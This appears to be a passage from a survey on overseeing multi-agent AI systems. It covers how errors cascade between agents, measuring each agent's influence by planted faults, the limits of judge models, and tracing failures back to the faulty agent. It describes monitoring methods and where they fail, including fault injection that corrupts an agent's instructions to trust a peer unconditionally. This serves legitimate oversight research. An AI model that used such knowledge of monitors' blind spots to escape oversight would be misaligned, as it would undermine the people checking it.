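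In a large random graph where each agent has an average of two live lines, about 80% of the agents are joined by live lines into one giant cluster, and the rest sit in small fragments. The best possible agent is almost certainly in the cluster, so an error there reaches about 80% of all agents. A random agent is in the cluster with probability 0.8, so an error there reaches 64% on average. With errors at three random agents, the chance that at least one is in the cluster is 99%, and the average reach is 79%, so two extra random seeds increase reach by about as much as knowing the entire graph.

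This is an argument against expensive surveys for marketers, but for an overseer it means that errors from ordinary agents can spread almost as far as errors from the most influential ones. Even in the team of thirteen, errors at two random agents reach 5.47 agents on average, more than the 4.75 for a single error at P. Where cascades start this easily, a watch list based on influence leaves most of the danger in place. The overseer would do better to watch the agents that err most often, since agents differ little in influence but may differ a lot in error rate.

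Ou and colleagues argue that this conclusion holds when errors spread by independent cascades but not by linear thresholds, where scattered random seeds may never give any agent enough agreeing sources. In their simulations, even twice as many random seeds usually failed to match better-chosen seeds.

Eckles and colleagues reply that the result is an average over random graphs and covers only cascades that reach a sizeable share of the network. In the hidden clique of ten agents, for example, about ten random seeds are needed to match the best one, though their own guarantee does not help in that case either. They add that extra seeds reduce the number of queries needed for a given reach.

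A few cascades started from random agents can indicate which case applies. If most die at once and the rest reach nearly every agent, the system resembles the random graph with a giant cluster, and a long search for the most influential agent would add little. If cascade sizes vary gradually from small to large, an agent's position probably matters more.

### Do agent populations have communities?

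The example team has obvious communities, but ARISEN saves nothing there, because a few short walks would visit most of the thirteen agents and all three teams would get the same size estimate. For a watch list of three, the right answer is one lead from each team, with a joint influence of 8.38. Three independent draws would land in three different teams only 22% of the time, so an overseer who knows the teams should pick the leads directly.

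Among larger populations, Moltbook is the best measured. It launched in January 2026, and its agents post in topic forums called submolts and comment on each other's posts. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026), a preliminary draft, covers the first three and a half days, and *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covers the first twelve days.

| Study | What links two agents | Agents | Communities | Modularity |
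|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | A comment or reply | 5,981 | 14 | 0.303 |
| Price and colleagues | A comment on a post | 14,067 | 56 | 0.299 |
| Price and colleagues | Posting in the same submolt | 9,999 | 79 | 0.653 |

The values are not strictly comparable, because Price and colleagues used a version of modularity that favours smaller groups. A later paper, *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026), found a modularity of 0.352 and called the division into communities relatively weak. The division is still stronger than chance would produce. In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) found substantially higher modularity in the real network than in random networks in which every agent kept its number of contacts.

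The comment network is a better guide to how errors spread than shared submolts are, because an agent that comments on a post has presumably read it, while two agents that post in the same submolt may never have read each other. Shared submolts can also reflect a common purpose or operator. For example, the 14 accounts in one tight group all promoted a single cryptocurrency.

In the comment network of Price and colleagues, 69.6% of links run between communities, or about 2,700 outside links per community. ARISEN's proof requires errors to stay inside a community, which here means each link could pass on an error at most once in 2,700 tries. But agents have fewer than five contacts on average inside their community, so for an error to spread widely there, each link would have to pass it on about once in five tries. No single rate meets both conditions, so ARISEN's guarantee does not apply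 to such a network, though the method might still work reasonably well, as it did on some human networks.

The links are also mostly one-way. Price and colleagues found that only about 1% were returned. Holtz found 20%, partly because that count includes replies to comments. ARISEN assumes two-way links, so it could confuse agents that read a lot with agents that many others read. On Moltbook, the 20 agents that commented most widely and the 20 whose posts drew the most attention from such commenters did not overlap.

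The concentration of attention is more useful to an overseer. Hou and Ji report that the top tenth of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions, so following a randomly chosen comment to its target leads to one of these agents almost half the time, compared with 10% for an agent drawn at random. Each step takes one probe and doesn't require knowledge of the communities.

Moltbook is weak evidence about agents that do a job together. Its agents don't depend on each other's posts to finish a task, people may run some of the accounts, and in the first days 34% of messages were exact copies of other messages. The comment data also leave out agents that read a post but didn't comment. In a working system that saves agents' inputs, an overseer could read the logs of about 50 random agents to check directly whether 70% or only 10% of their sources lie outside their own team, and whether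 the same few agents keep appearing among those sources.

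## How is an agent's influence measured by injecting errors?

Logs show who reads whom, but not how much one agent's mistake would change what the others write. To measure that, an overseer can plant a known error at one agent, run the task and count how many others adopt it. Results vary so much between runs that testing every agent equally often can use up the available runs before the ranking is clear. An overseer can save runs by no longer testing agents whose errors seem to spread little, or by measuring how each agent handles errors in its input and calculating the spread from that.

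### A paired test

Suppose the team of thirteen is preparing a product launch for May. The overseer runs the task unaltered and saves every message, then runs it again with the same models and settings but changes "May" to "March" in A1's first report to A. The overseer compares every later message with its counterpart in the first run. If A schedules the work for March, P passes the new date on, and B objects that the launch is in May, then A and P have adopted the error and B has not. To estimate A1's influence, the overseer averages the number of adopters over many such pairs, counting A1 as the seed and subtracting any agents that also write "March" in the unaltered runs.

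Two runs also differ for reasons unrelated to the planted error, because language models choose their words partly at random. Once the runs diverge, some messages have no counterpart in the other run. Planting an error that agents are unlikely to make by themselves helps, because the overseer can then look for that error instead of for any difference. The same unaltered runs can serve as the comparison for all thirteen agents, so 100 tests per agent take 1,400 runs instead of 2,600.

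The result depends on where the experimenter inserts the error. Xie and colleagues added theirs to the target agent's standing instructions, so their test partly measured how readily the agent follows instructions. Changing A1's report on its way to A avoids this, but A1 still has the original value, May, and may correct A in the next round. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a method that produces errors closer to ordinary mistakes. The software waits until the agent has written a request to a tool, then changes one value before sending it, for example from London to Manchester. The agent gets a genuine answer to the wrong question and can catch the mistake only by noticing that the answer doesn't fit.

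The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can alter messages between agents, calls to language models and calls to tools. It saves matching traces of the altered and unaltered runs but does not yet compare them automatically. In *Aegis*, a language model automatically inserts errors suited to the context into successful runs. The resulting dataset has 9,533 runs, each labelled with the faulty agent and the type of error.

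### Who decides whether an agent has adopted the error?

A language model usually does the judging because people would take too long to read thousands of messages. It has to distinguish an agent that believes an error from one that quotes the error to object to it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) documents a case where the judge failed to make this distinction. Three agents planned a trip, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. When the agents could read each other's outputs, the share of facts that the judge marked as contradicted rose from 0.289 to 0.554. An earlier version of the study attributed this rise to the wrong city spreading between agents.

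The judge was told to count any incompatible statement as an error, so it would have counted "The booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona." Rodrigues had three models from different companies relabel the same outputs, distinguishing wrong values stated as fact from wrong values attributed to another source. The share of facts that agents stated wrongly changed by −0.021, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In 49 of 50 outputs from the booking agent's two teammates, the wrong city appeared only as somebody else's claim. When the agents ran on a Llama model, 2 of 40 such outputs adopted the wrong city.

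A judge that counts mentions can change the ranking of agents as well as their totals. An error from P reaches three leads, all of which may quote and reject it, while an error from a worker reaches only one lead. The judge would overstate influence most for the agents with the most readers, even if no reader accepted the error.

The three new judges agreed well, but no human has checked their labels yet. In later trials with two Claude models as judges, the change was −0.051 when both had to agree that an output stated a wrong value and +0.016 when one was enough. The agents were also instructed to point out discrepancies, so they may have objected more often than agents in other systems would.

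A judge's mistakes do less damage when they are equally likely for every agent. Suppose a judge misses 10% of adoptions and wrongly reports adoption for 10% of the agents that did not adopt. The expected order of the agents stays the same, but the gap between P and a lead shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4. An overseer would need about 240 runs from each, instead of 185, before the gap was twice its standard error. Judging is also cheap compared with running the team again. Rodrigues's relabelling took 5,757 calls to small models and cost $2.71, so an overseer can afford several judges.

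### Different errors give different answers

An agent's measured influence depends on which error the overseer plants. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 types of fault into three systems: MetaGPT, which writes code in a one-way pipeline; Table-Critic, which answers questions about tables and has a judge that can send work back; and Camel, which pairs two agents, here for online shopping. They introduced the faults by altering prompts, rewriting messages and tool calls, or duplicating messages or sending them to the wrong agents.

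For each fault, Jia and colleagues report a robustness score, which is the share of the tasks the system solved without the fault that it also solved with the fault. In MetaGPT, fabricated facts cut the score to 23% with DeepSeek-V3 and 45% with GPT-5. Duplicated or misdirected messages left the score above 93%. An overseer who tested only message delivery would therefore miss the system's vulnerability to fabricated facts.

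The lowest scores came when one agent's instructions were corrupted to make it trust another agent unconditionally and that other agent then made a mistake. MetaGPT's score fell to zero. Table-Critic kept 71% of its score with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6% with GPT-5, because the GPT-5 judge followed the corrupted instruction and the DeepSeek-V3 judge often ignored it. A checker's instructions can determine how much influence the agent it checks has. Planting an error while the checker's instructions are intact would not reveal this danger.

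The robustness score probably overstates the damage. Each task ran once without the fault and once with it, so a task that the system solves only some of the time can count as a failure caused by the fault. This matters most for Camel, which solved only 33% to 38% of its tasks without a fault. When Camel repaired a faulty tool call, it still finished only 68% to 82% of the tasks. Repeating the unaltered runs would have shown how much of that loss was chance. Jia and colleagues injected faults at preset points and report results by type of fault, so their study does not rank the agents.

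### How many runs a ranking takes

Counting appearances in random cascades saves runs only if errors cross lines equally easily in both directions. An overseer who can't assume that has to plant errors at every agent separately. Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of runs that is enough however the results are distributed. If each result lies within a range $R$, then all $m$ averages are within $t$ of their true values with probability at least $1-\delta$ once each agent has had

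$$n\ \ge\ \frac{R^2\ln(2m/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

runs. In the team of thirteen, $m=13$. Even the seed may ignore a planted error, so the number of adopters can be anything from 0 to 13, and $R=13$. For 95% confidence, $\delta=0.05$.

To tell two agents apart, we need each average to be off by less than half the gap between them. Leads and workers differ by 1.375, so $t=0.69$, and the formula gives about 1,100 runs per agent, or about 14,500 for the whole team. P and a lead differ by 0.5, so $t=0.25$, and the formula gives about 8,500 runs per agent, or about 110,000 for the whole team.

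These numbers are much higher than necessary because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which every error reaches either all the agents or none. Cascades in this team vary less, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 to 2.5. With that value and a normal approximation, meeting the same requirements takes about 110 runs per agent to separate leads from workers and about 780 to separate P from a lead. The second figure still means about 10,000 runs for the team.

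Most of those runs would go to workers that are clearly not the best. Sequential halving avoids this by dropping the weaker half of the agents after each round and dividing the next round's runs among the rest. With 1,200 runs, the overseer might spend 300 in each of four rounds:

| Round | Agents tested | Runs for each | Agents kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 23 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | about 43 | 4 |
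| 3 | 4 | 75 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 150 | 1 |

If the overseer also keeps the results from earlier rounds, P and its last rival end up with about 290 runs each. Under a normal approximation, the overseer then picks P more than 95% of the time. If the 1,200 runs are split equally, each agent gets 92 and the overseer picks P about 82% of the time. An equal split would need more than twice as many runs to pick P as often as the first method.

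With so few tests per agent, sequential halving can miss an agent whose errors are usually harmless but occasionally disastrous. Suppose one agent in a system of 1,000 makes errors that reach everyone in 2% of runs and no one else in the other 98%. Its influence is about 21, but there is a 63% chance that none of its 23 tests will show an error spreading, so the overseer would probably drop it in the first round. Sequential halving also finds the best single agent to watch, not the best group, so an overseer who can watch two agents would still have to test pairs among the last four.

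### Letting earlier results choose the next test

Sequential halving is one answer to a bandit problem, in which a tester divides a fixed number of tries among options with uncertain payoffs and uses each result to choose the next try. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) applies this idea to tests of language-model agents. It has 70 test scenarios and a limited number of runs, and after each result it updates its estimate of which scenarios are likely to expose a failure. An overseer could apply the method to agents instead of scenarios, but it would need some changes because it records only whether a test failed, not how many agents adopted the error.

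Lineage-driven fault injection, a related method for testing ordinary software, targets the dependencies whose disruption is most likely to invalidate an outcome, according to *When Messages Go Wrong*. In the team of thirteen, an overseer could start from the final answer, find the messages it depended on, and plant errors in those first. This would quickly find agents that can spoil the answer, but it could miss an agent whose errors spread widely without affecting the answer in that run.

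### Measuring how each agent responds

Learning more from each run also reduces the number of runs needed. When an error planted at A1 reaches P, the run also shows how A and P responded to it. Yu and colleagues' method, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), builds on such measurements by multiplying agents' responses along each path.

At every node, meaning a single call to an agent, an observer model scores the difference between the paired runs from 0 to 1 in four respects: factual errors, hallucinations, faithfulness to sources, and irrelevance. Each input or output therefore has a list of four scores. For node $v$, the model is

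$$\mathbf{x}_v^{\text{in}}=K_v\,\mathbf{f}_v,\qquad \mathbf{x}_v^{\text{out}}=M_v\,\mathbf{x}_v^{\text{in}}.$$

Here $\mathbf f_v$ lists the differences in everything that feeds into the node, including other agents' messages. $K_v$ describes how much each difference changes the node's input, and $M_v$ describes how the agent turns a changed input into a changed output. $M_v$ is a $4 \times 4$ matrix because one kind of error in the input can cause another kind in the output. For example, a factual error in the input may also make the output irrelevant.

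Yu and colleagues estimate both tables from paired runs. For $M_v$, they look for the non-negative table that best predicts the observed outputs, with a small penalty on large entries:

$$M_v=\arg\min_{M\ge 0}\ \sum\bigl\|\mathbf{x}_v^{\text{out}}-M\mathbf{x}_v^{\text{in}}\bigr\|^2+0.1\,\|M\|^2.$$

They fit $K_v$ in the same way. The sum includes every paired run in the fitting data, wherever the error started, so tests at different agents all contribute to the estimate for P.

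The local responses then combine along the graph. For example, using a single score instead of four, suppose a planted error changes A1's input by 0.8. A1 passes on 90% of the change, so its output changes by 0.72. If A1's message has half the weight in A's input, that input changes by 0.36. A passes on half of that, or 0.18. A's message has half the weight in P's input, and P passes on the full change in its input, so P's output changes by 0.09, about 11% of the original change.

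When several routes lead to the same agent, REPA adds up their contributions. Let $\mathbf z$ be the measured change where the error enters, and let $W$ hold the effect of each node's output on the next node's output. The predicted change in the final answer is

$$\hat{\mathbf y}=C\,(I+W+W^2+\dots+W^L)\,MB\,\mathbf z.$$

$B$ specifies where the error enters, $M$ contains all the agents' response tables, and $C$ selects the final output. The sum stops at $L$, the length of the longest route. It resembles Katz centrality, but uses measured responses instead of the same passing probability for every line.

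An overseer could estimate influence, rather than damage to the answer, by defining $C$ as the sum of the changes in all agents' outputs. Yu and colleagues did not test this. The sum also wouldn't show how many agents adopted the error, because ten slightly altered messages could add up to as much as one completely wrong message.

### How well REPA predicts

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six workflows, in which agents worked in sequence, voted in parallel, debated, reported up a hierarchy, gave each other a few rounds of feedback, or all exchanged messages in a mesh. The main questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia documents. The table shows how well each method ranked the test conditions by how much the final output changed, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

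| Method | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scale factor for all changes | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| One factor for each of the four scores | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Direct regression from source to final output | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| REPA | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

REPA's lead is good evidence that local responses contain useful information, but the comparison favours REPA. Direct regression used one formula for all the places where an error could enter a workflow, while REPA took the place into account. A separate regression for each place would have been a stronger baseline. The correlation covers different types of error as well as different places, so it doesn't show how well REPA would rank agents for the same error.

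The observer adds some uncertainty. Yu and colleagues checked DeepSeek-V4-Pro against the combined judgement of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 200 pairs of answers. Agreement was 0.87 for factual errors and 0.60 for hallucinations, where 1 is perfect. However, the predictions in the table relied on an older scoring procedure. Its prompts included notes about the planned error and an instruction not to treat them as evidence. If the scoring model used the notes anyway, the changes could have looked more predictable than they were.

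REPA ranks changes much better than it predicts their size. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression. In a wider test on ten subject areas, the average rank correlation was 0.81. For questions about DNA, the correlation was 0.93 and the average error was 0.02. For photosynthesis, the correlation was 0.82, but the average error was 0.39. The ranking is enough for an overseer who has already decided to watch three agents, but deciding whether any agent is dangerous enough to watch requires knowing the size of the changes.

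Yu and colleagues recommend about 100 measurements per role. With 100 measurements, the spread of the estimates was 19% to 24% of the spread with five, and with 150 it was 16% to 19%. Averaging any independent measurements would give about 22% and 18%, because the spread is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. The estimates therefore keep getting more precise after 100, and the recommendation is a compromise between precision and the number of runs. At best, 100 pairs of runs would supply 100 measurements at each of the thirteen agents, but in practice it takes more because many errors disappear before they reach every agent.

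### Errors in shared input

The experiments also compared errors in an input shared by several agents with errors at a single agent. Averaged over the six workflows, a factual error in the shared input lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while the same kind of error at one agent lowered it by about 2 to 4. Teams using the largest model were no safer, losing between 21 and 33 points to errors in the shared input.

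An overseer should therefore include shared documents in the search, treating each as an agent whose output all the others read. In the worst example, the accuracy of a mesh of agents running on the 14B model fell from 38% to 8%. Agents in a mesh can normally correct each other, but not if they all start from the same false statement.

Because a single agent's error has a small effect on final accuracy, ranking agents by that measure takes many runs. If a team answers 35% of questions correctly, it takes about 2,000 runs with the error and 2,000 without it for a 3-point drop to be twice its standard error. Testing both versions on the same questions somewhat reduces the number of runs needed. Counting the agents that adopt the error uses more of the information in each run.

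### Finding and repairing a disabled agent

The same measurements can help to find an agent that has stopped doing its job. If A's work gets worse, the cause may be A itself or poor input from A1. REPA subtracts the decline that an agent's sources explain and keeps what is left:

$$r_v=\max\Bigl(0,\ \Delta h_v-\sum_{u}w_{vu}\,\Delta h_u\Bigr),$$

where $\Delta h_v$ is the decline in agent $v$'s work and $w_{vu}$ is the share of $u$'s decline that normally carries over to $v$. If A1's work declines by 0.8, A's by 0.6, and 70% normally carries over, then A1 explains 0.56 of A's decline. A is left with only 0.04, and A1 is the likelier source.

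Yu and colleagues tested this by telling the first agent in each workflow to produce only a placeholder. REPA identified the source 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that picks out large local changes, and reduced false alarms from 23% to 5%. An agent that produces a placeholder is much easier to detect than one that makes a plausible false claim, and the test covered only one location.

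In a repair experiment, they disabled one or two agents in teams running on the 14B model, then used each method to pick one agent whose original prompt would be restored. Accuracy was 17% without repair and 31% when REPA was used to pick the agent, compared with 32% for the undamaged teams. REPA did better than picking at random, always picking the last agent, or picking the agent with the largest local change. An overseer using REPA for repair needs a healthy run of the same task for comparison. Even the undamaged teams answered about two thirds of the questions wrong, so it's unclear how much the choice of agent would matter in a more capable team.

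A retrieval experiment, with no planted errors, used REPA to choose one agent to receive relevant documents. Accuracy was an average of 19 points higher than in teams that received no documents, and token use was 16% higher. Giving the documents to every agent used nearly twice as many tokens as giving them to one. Accuracy was then 2 points higher with the 9B model, 4 points lower with the 122B model, and clearly higher with the 14B model. The experiment did not test whether true statements spread through a team in the same way as false ones. If they do, the best agent to inform is also one whose errors are dangerous.

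### Where local measurements fall short

REPA assumes that effects add up, so it misses errors that an agent adopts only when several sources agree. If lead A takes the majority view of its three workers, injecting an error into one worker at a time produces no response, and REPA predicts that errors in two workers would also be harmless. Injecting errors into pairs of workers under the same lead would reveal their combined effect, but with three leads there are nine such pairs to test.

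The method also requires the overseer to see every agent's input and output and to follow the workflow call by call. All six test workflows were fixed in advance. If agents choose which agents to contact, the fitted responses may still hold, but the overseer doesn't know which ones to multiply until the run is over. Each tested team ran on a single Qwen model with between 9 and 122 billion parameters, so how well the method works for mixed teams or for the strongest current models is unknown.

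REPA ranks agents better than it estimates the magnitude of their influence, so its most promising use is to draw up a shortlist. The overseer can then plant the same error at each agent on the shortlist and directly count how many others adopt it, without using hundreds of runs on agents that hardly affect the others.

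## After a failure, how well can its origin be traced?

After a failure, the error has already spread, and the overseer wants to find the agent and step where it first appeared. The probe budget is now the number of messages the overseer can examine or steps it can replay. If a known false claim passed down a chain and stayed in every later message, a handful of checks is enough to find where it started. In most real failures, the overseer doesn't know what the mistake was, and the best methods of 2026 identify the right step in about half of short traces and a little over a third of long ones.

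### Halving the trace

Suppose a false date entered a chain at one of 16 handoffs and is still in the final report. The overseer reads the message at the eighth handoff. If it contains the false date, the error entered at one of the first eight handoffs, and otherwise at one of the last eight. Each check halves the possibilities, so four checks find the handoff. Programmers use the same method, bisection, to find which change broke a program.

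Now suppose a language model does the checking and misses a quarter of the infected messages but never raises a false alarm. After one miss, the search continues in the wrong half and can't recover. Averaged over the 16 possible origins, the search succeeds 59% of the time. If the model checks each message three times, and one detection is enough to mark it as infected, the model misses an infected message with probability $0.25^3$, or about 1.6%. The search then takes 12 checks and succeeds 97% of the time.

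That calculation assumes the three checks are independent, but repeated readings of one text by the same model are not. A model that overlooks an inflated cost figure because it looks plausible will probably overlook it again. If half of the misses come from such blind spots and the rest from chance, three readings still miss about 13% of infected messages. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that combining several automated readers does not by itself make their verdict reliable. Looking up the true date once would help more than a fourth reading.

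Bisection also needs the error to persist. Suppose the wrong date entered at handoff 3, an agent corrected it at handoff 7, and another agent brought it back from an old file at handoff 11. The first check finds a clean message, and the search ends at handoff 11 without revealing the earlier mistake. Rewording causes a worse failure. If a wrong figure has become a wrong conclusion by handoff 8, a checker that looks for the figure finds nothing, and the search moves to the wrong half.

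In a team with branches, the overseer can instead trace an error backwards through the agents' saved inputs. If P's answer contains a wrong figure that came from an agent below it, the overseer needs at most six checks. It examines the three leads' reports, then the reports of the workers under the lead whose report contains the figure.

### Guessing the origin from the list of adopters

Sometimes the overseer knows which agents adopted an error but not in what order, for example when several firms disclose only what their agents believed at the end. Shah and Zaman (2009), in *Rumors in a Network*, studied this problem for rumours that people never drop. In their model, the rumour crosses each two-way connection after a random delay, with all delays drawn from the same exponential distribution.

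For each candidate, they count the orders in which the rumour could have reached everyone who has it. Suppose that P, A, B, A1 and A2 have adopted an error. If it started at A, then P must have adopted it before B, but any order that respects this is possible, which leaves 12 orders. There are 8 orders if it started at P, 3 each for A1 and A2, and 2 for B. This count is the candidate's rumour centrality. For $N$ adopters that form a tree, it equals

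$$R(v)=N!\prod_{u}\frac{1}{T_u^{v}},$$

where $T_u^{v}$ is the number of adopters, $u$ included, that an error from $v$ can reach only through $u$. For A as the origin, this number is 5 for A itself, 2 for P and 1 for each of the others, so $R(\text{A})=120/10=12$. In a tree, the highest-scoring agent is also the one with the smallest total distance to the other adopters.

The agent with the highest count is the most probable origin if all agents have equally many connections. In the team of thirteen they don't, and the answer changes. If every agent was equally likely to make the mistake, A1 and A2 each have a 34% chance of being the origin, compared with 22% for A and 8% for P. An error at A1 can only go to A first, whereas one that started at A could just as easily have reached A3, which didn't adopt it. The count favours well-connected nodes, and Shah and Zaman reduce this bias by multiplying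 the count by the probability of one typical order.

Even the best guess is often wrong. On a line, the chance of finding the source falls towards zero as the rumour spreads, because the method picks the middle of the affected stretch and the source may be far to one side. In an endless tree where everyone has three connections, the chance is 25%. With more connections it rises only slightly, to at most 31% according to *Rumor Source Detection under Querying with Untruthful Answers* (Choi, Moon and colleagues, 2017). The chance approaches 100% in trees whose branches grow more slowly and evenly, if the source has enough branches. Observing several rumours from the same source also helps a lot, according to the survey *Detection of Rumors and Their Sources in Social Networks* (2025). This would help trace an agent that keeps making mistakes.

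Follow-up questions raise the odds of finding the source much further. Choi and colleagues let an investigator ask people "Are you the source?" and "Who told you?", and assume that some answers are false. The investigator starts at the person with the highest rumour centrality, asks the second question several times, moves to the neighbour named most often, and repeats. This works as long as people name the right neighbour more often than they would by picking one at random. According to their bounds, halving the chance of failure takes almost twice as many questions if the investigator can only ask "Are you the source?", but only a few more if they can also ask "Who told you?" In simulations on a Facebook network, the investigator found the source almost every time with about 200 questions when more than half of the answers were true.

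An AI agent's saved input is better evidence of who told it something than the agent's own answer. An overseer who has to ask the agent may get the same wrong answer every time, whereas the bounds of Choi and colleagues assume independent answers. Complete logs also record the order of events, which makes rumour centrality unnecessary, but recognising the mistake is still difficult.

### Reading the trace of a failed run

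The standard benchmark for tracing a failure to its origin is Who&When, from Zhang and colleagues. It contains 126 short traces from automatically designed teams and 58 longer ones from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. The short traces average 9 steps, and the long ones average 29, with a maximum of 130. In 2025, the best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of failures and the right step in 14.2%.

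The table gives accuracy in percent. The GPT-4o rows are for a judge that didn't know the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Agent, long traces | Step, long traces | Agent, short traces | Step, short traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o, whole trace at once | 53.4 | 3.5 | 51.1 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 32.8 | 8.8 | 26.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o, halving the trace | 36.2 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 16.6 |
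| EMFA with GPT-4o | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.9 | 35.7 | 65.1 | 52.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6 | 39.3 | 61.9 | 46.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.1 | 35.7 | 66.7 | 50.8 |

The halving method resembles bisection, but the model had to guess which half contained an unknown mistake. The method did worse than chance on short traces. Zhang and colleagues also found that the methods worked better in aggregate. Each method got many single cases wrong, but correctly identified the agent most often responsible across all the Magentic-One failures.

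*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that first finds the step where the failure became visible. EMFA then follows the information used in that step backwards through the trace, and reads forwards again to mark where errors entered, passed through or disappeared. It looks separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. A language model then chooses among at most four candidates by judging which repair would have made the run succeed. Without tracing how errors spread, step accuracy on long traces fell from 32.8% to 1.7%.

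The last three rows come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which used prompting alone. Newer models therefore do about as well with just a prompt as GPT-4o does with a specialized method. But the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 28 long and 63 short traces. On the long traces, Opus 4.8 traced just one more failure correctly than Opus 5, and its true step accuracy could be anywhere from about 24% to 58%. It's also unclear whether a stronger model would improve EMFA, because three newer open-weight models did worse in it than GPT-4o.

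Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of small open models to pick out the faulty step. With Qwen 7B, it found the step in 47.6% of short traces, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. They conclude that models' activations contain more information about the mistake than their answers do. However, the classifier learned from labelled failures, so it may partly have learned where in a trace the labels tend to occur.

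*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) proposes guarding against that problem by crediting a method only if it beats the best of three rules that always name the first, middle or last step. The position of the label varies between benchmarks. According to *CoLFA* (2026), when the decisive error was a decision, an agent other than the one that wrote the final output made it in 36.8% of the long Who&When traces and in 65.3% of the multi-agent traces of another benchmark, LongRCA. Starting with the agent that delivered the wrong answer would therefore often miss the origin.

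In newer benchmarks, developers plant the errors so that they know where each failure began. One of these, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), its developers injected one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. These failures may be easier to diagnose than real ones, because a planted error can apparently look out of place in a way that an agent's own mistake doesn't. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that the benchmark contains cues that let a predictor match or beat GPT-4.1 without comparing any steps with each other.

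In a separate test on 1,354 runs with planted faults, *VERSE* (2026) named the exact step 36.9% of the time and came within one step 57.3% of the time. When the fault was a deleted edit, which leaves no faulty message to point at, the judge named the exact step only 4.4% of the time but came within one step 87.8% of the time. For an overseer who will read the surrounding messages anyway, an approximate location is nearly as useful as the exact step.

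The contents of the trace also matter. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites gains of up to 76.5% when a judge sees the agents' inputs as well as their outputs. Linking each claim to its source in the trace would help further.

### Passing risk along the trace

A judge that names a single step gives the overseer little help when it names the wrong one. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) presents IE-Prop, which instead estimates the probability that each agent's output is wrong. It works through a completed trace from the first agent to the last. It bases each estimate on signs of the agent's own uncertainty, then adjusts it for every message the agent received, depending on how the agent responded.

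For each exchange, the model learns two numbers from the text of both agents: $\delta^{(0)}$, the effect on the receiver's error risk if the sender was right, and $\delta^{(1)}$, the effect if the sender was wrong. It weights them by the sender's estimated risk $r_p$:

$$r_v=\sigma\Bigl(b_v+\sum_{p}\bigl[(1-r_p)\,\delta^{(0)}_{pv}+r_p\,\delta^{(1)}_{pv}\bigr]\Bigr).$$

Here $b_v$ expresses the receiver's own uncertainty as log-odds, and $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability.

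Suppose A1 has a 60% risk of being wrong, and A's own uncertainty gives $b=-1$, a risk of 27%. If A seems to have copied A1's figure, the effect might be $-1$ if A1 is right and $+2$ if A1 is wrong. The adjustment is then $0.4\times(-1)+0.6\times2=0.8$, which raises A's risk to 45%. If A seems to have checked the figure and replaced it, the effects might be $+0.5$ and $-1$, which lowers A's risk to 20%. In PropUQ-MAS, an earlier method, a less reliable-looking sender could never lower the receiver's estimated risk.

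Ganguly and colleagues tested teams of four agents arranged in a chain, a fully connected group or a hierarchy. The agents ran on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and answered school mathematics problems (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedQA) and general questions (WebQA). To train the method, they marked every agent's answer as right or wrong. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that the method gives a wrong final answer a higher risk score than a right one. Guessing would score 0.5.

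In 46 of 54 comparisons on the first two datasets, IE-Prop beat a baseline that used only the final agent's text and uncertainty. The gain averaged about 0.05 and was smallest in chains, at about 0.02. Most of the chain's gain seems to depend on carrying risk over several steps, because the average over all three datasets fell from 0.655 to 0.631 when the method used only the sender's own uncertainty.

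IE-Prop's advantage over PropUQ-MAS is less certain. With the 4-billion-parameter model and uncertainty measured from the model's output probabilities, PropUQ-MAS averaged 0.78 on the same two datasets and IE-Prop averaged 0.77. IE-Prop scored much higher when the agents stated their uncertainty in words, and with the smaller models. The tests did not include models of the size that companies deploy.

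IE-Prop also doesn't name an origin. An overseer could start reading where the risk first jumps, but Ganguly and colleagues didn't test this. They note that the learned effects are associations, so a high $\delta^{(1)}$ means such exchanges tend to accompany errors, but doesn't prove that the message caused one.

### Replaying the run with one step changed

Reading a trace alone cannot rule out coincidence. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) gives the example of failed verification, which is common in failed runs but also in successful ones. To test whether a step caused the failure, the overseer has to correct it, keep everything before it, and let the agents redo the rest. EMFA instead has a model predict the outcome. The experts who labelled Who&When also relied on judgement.

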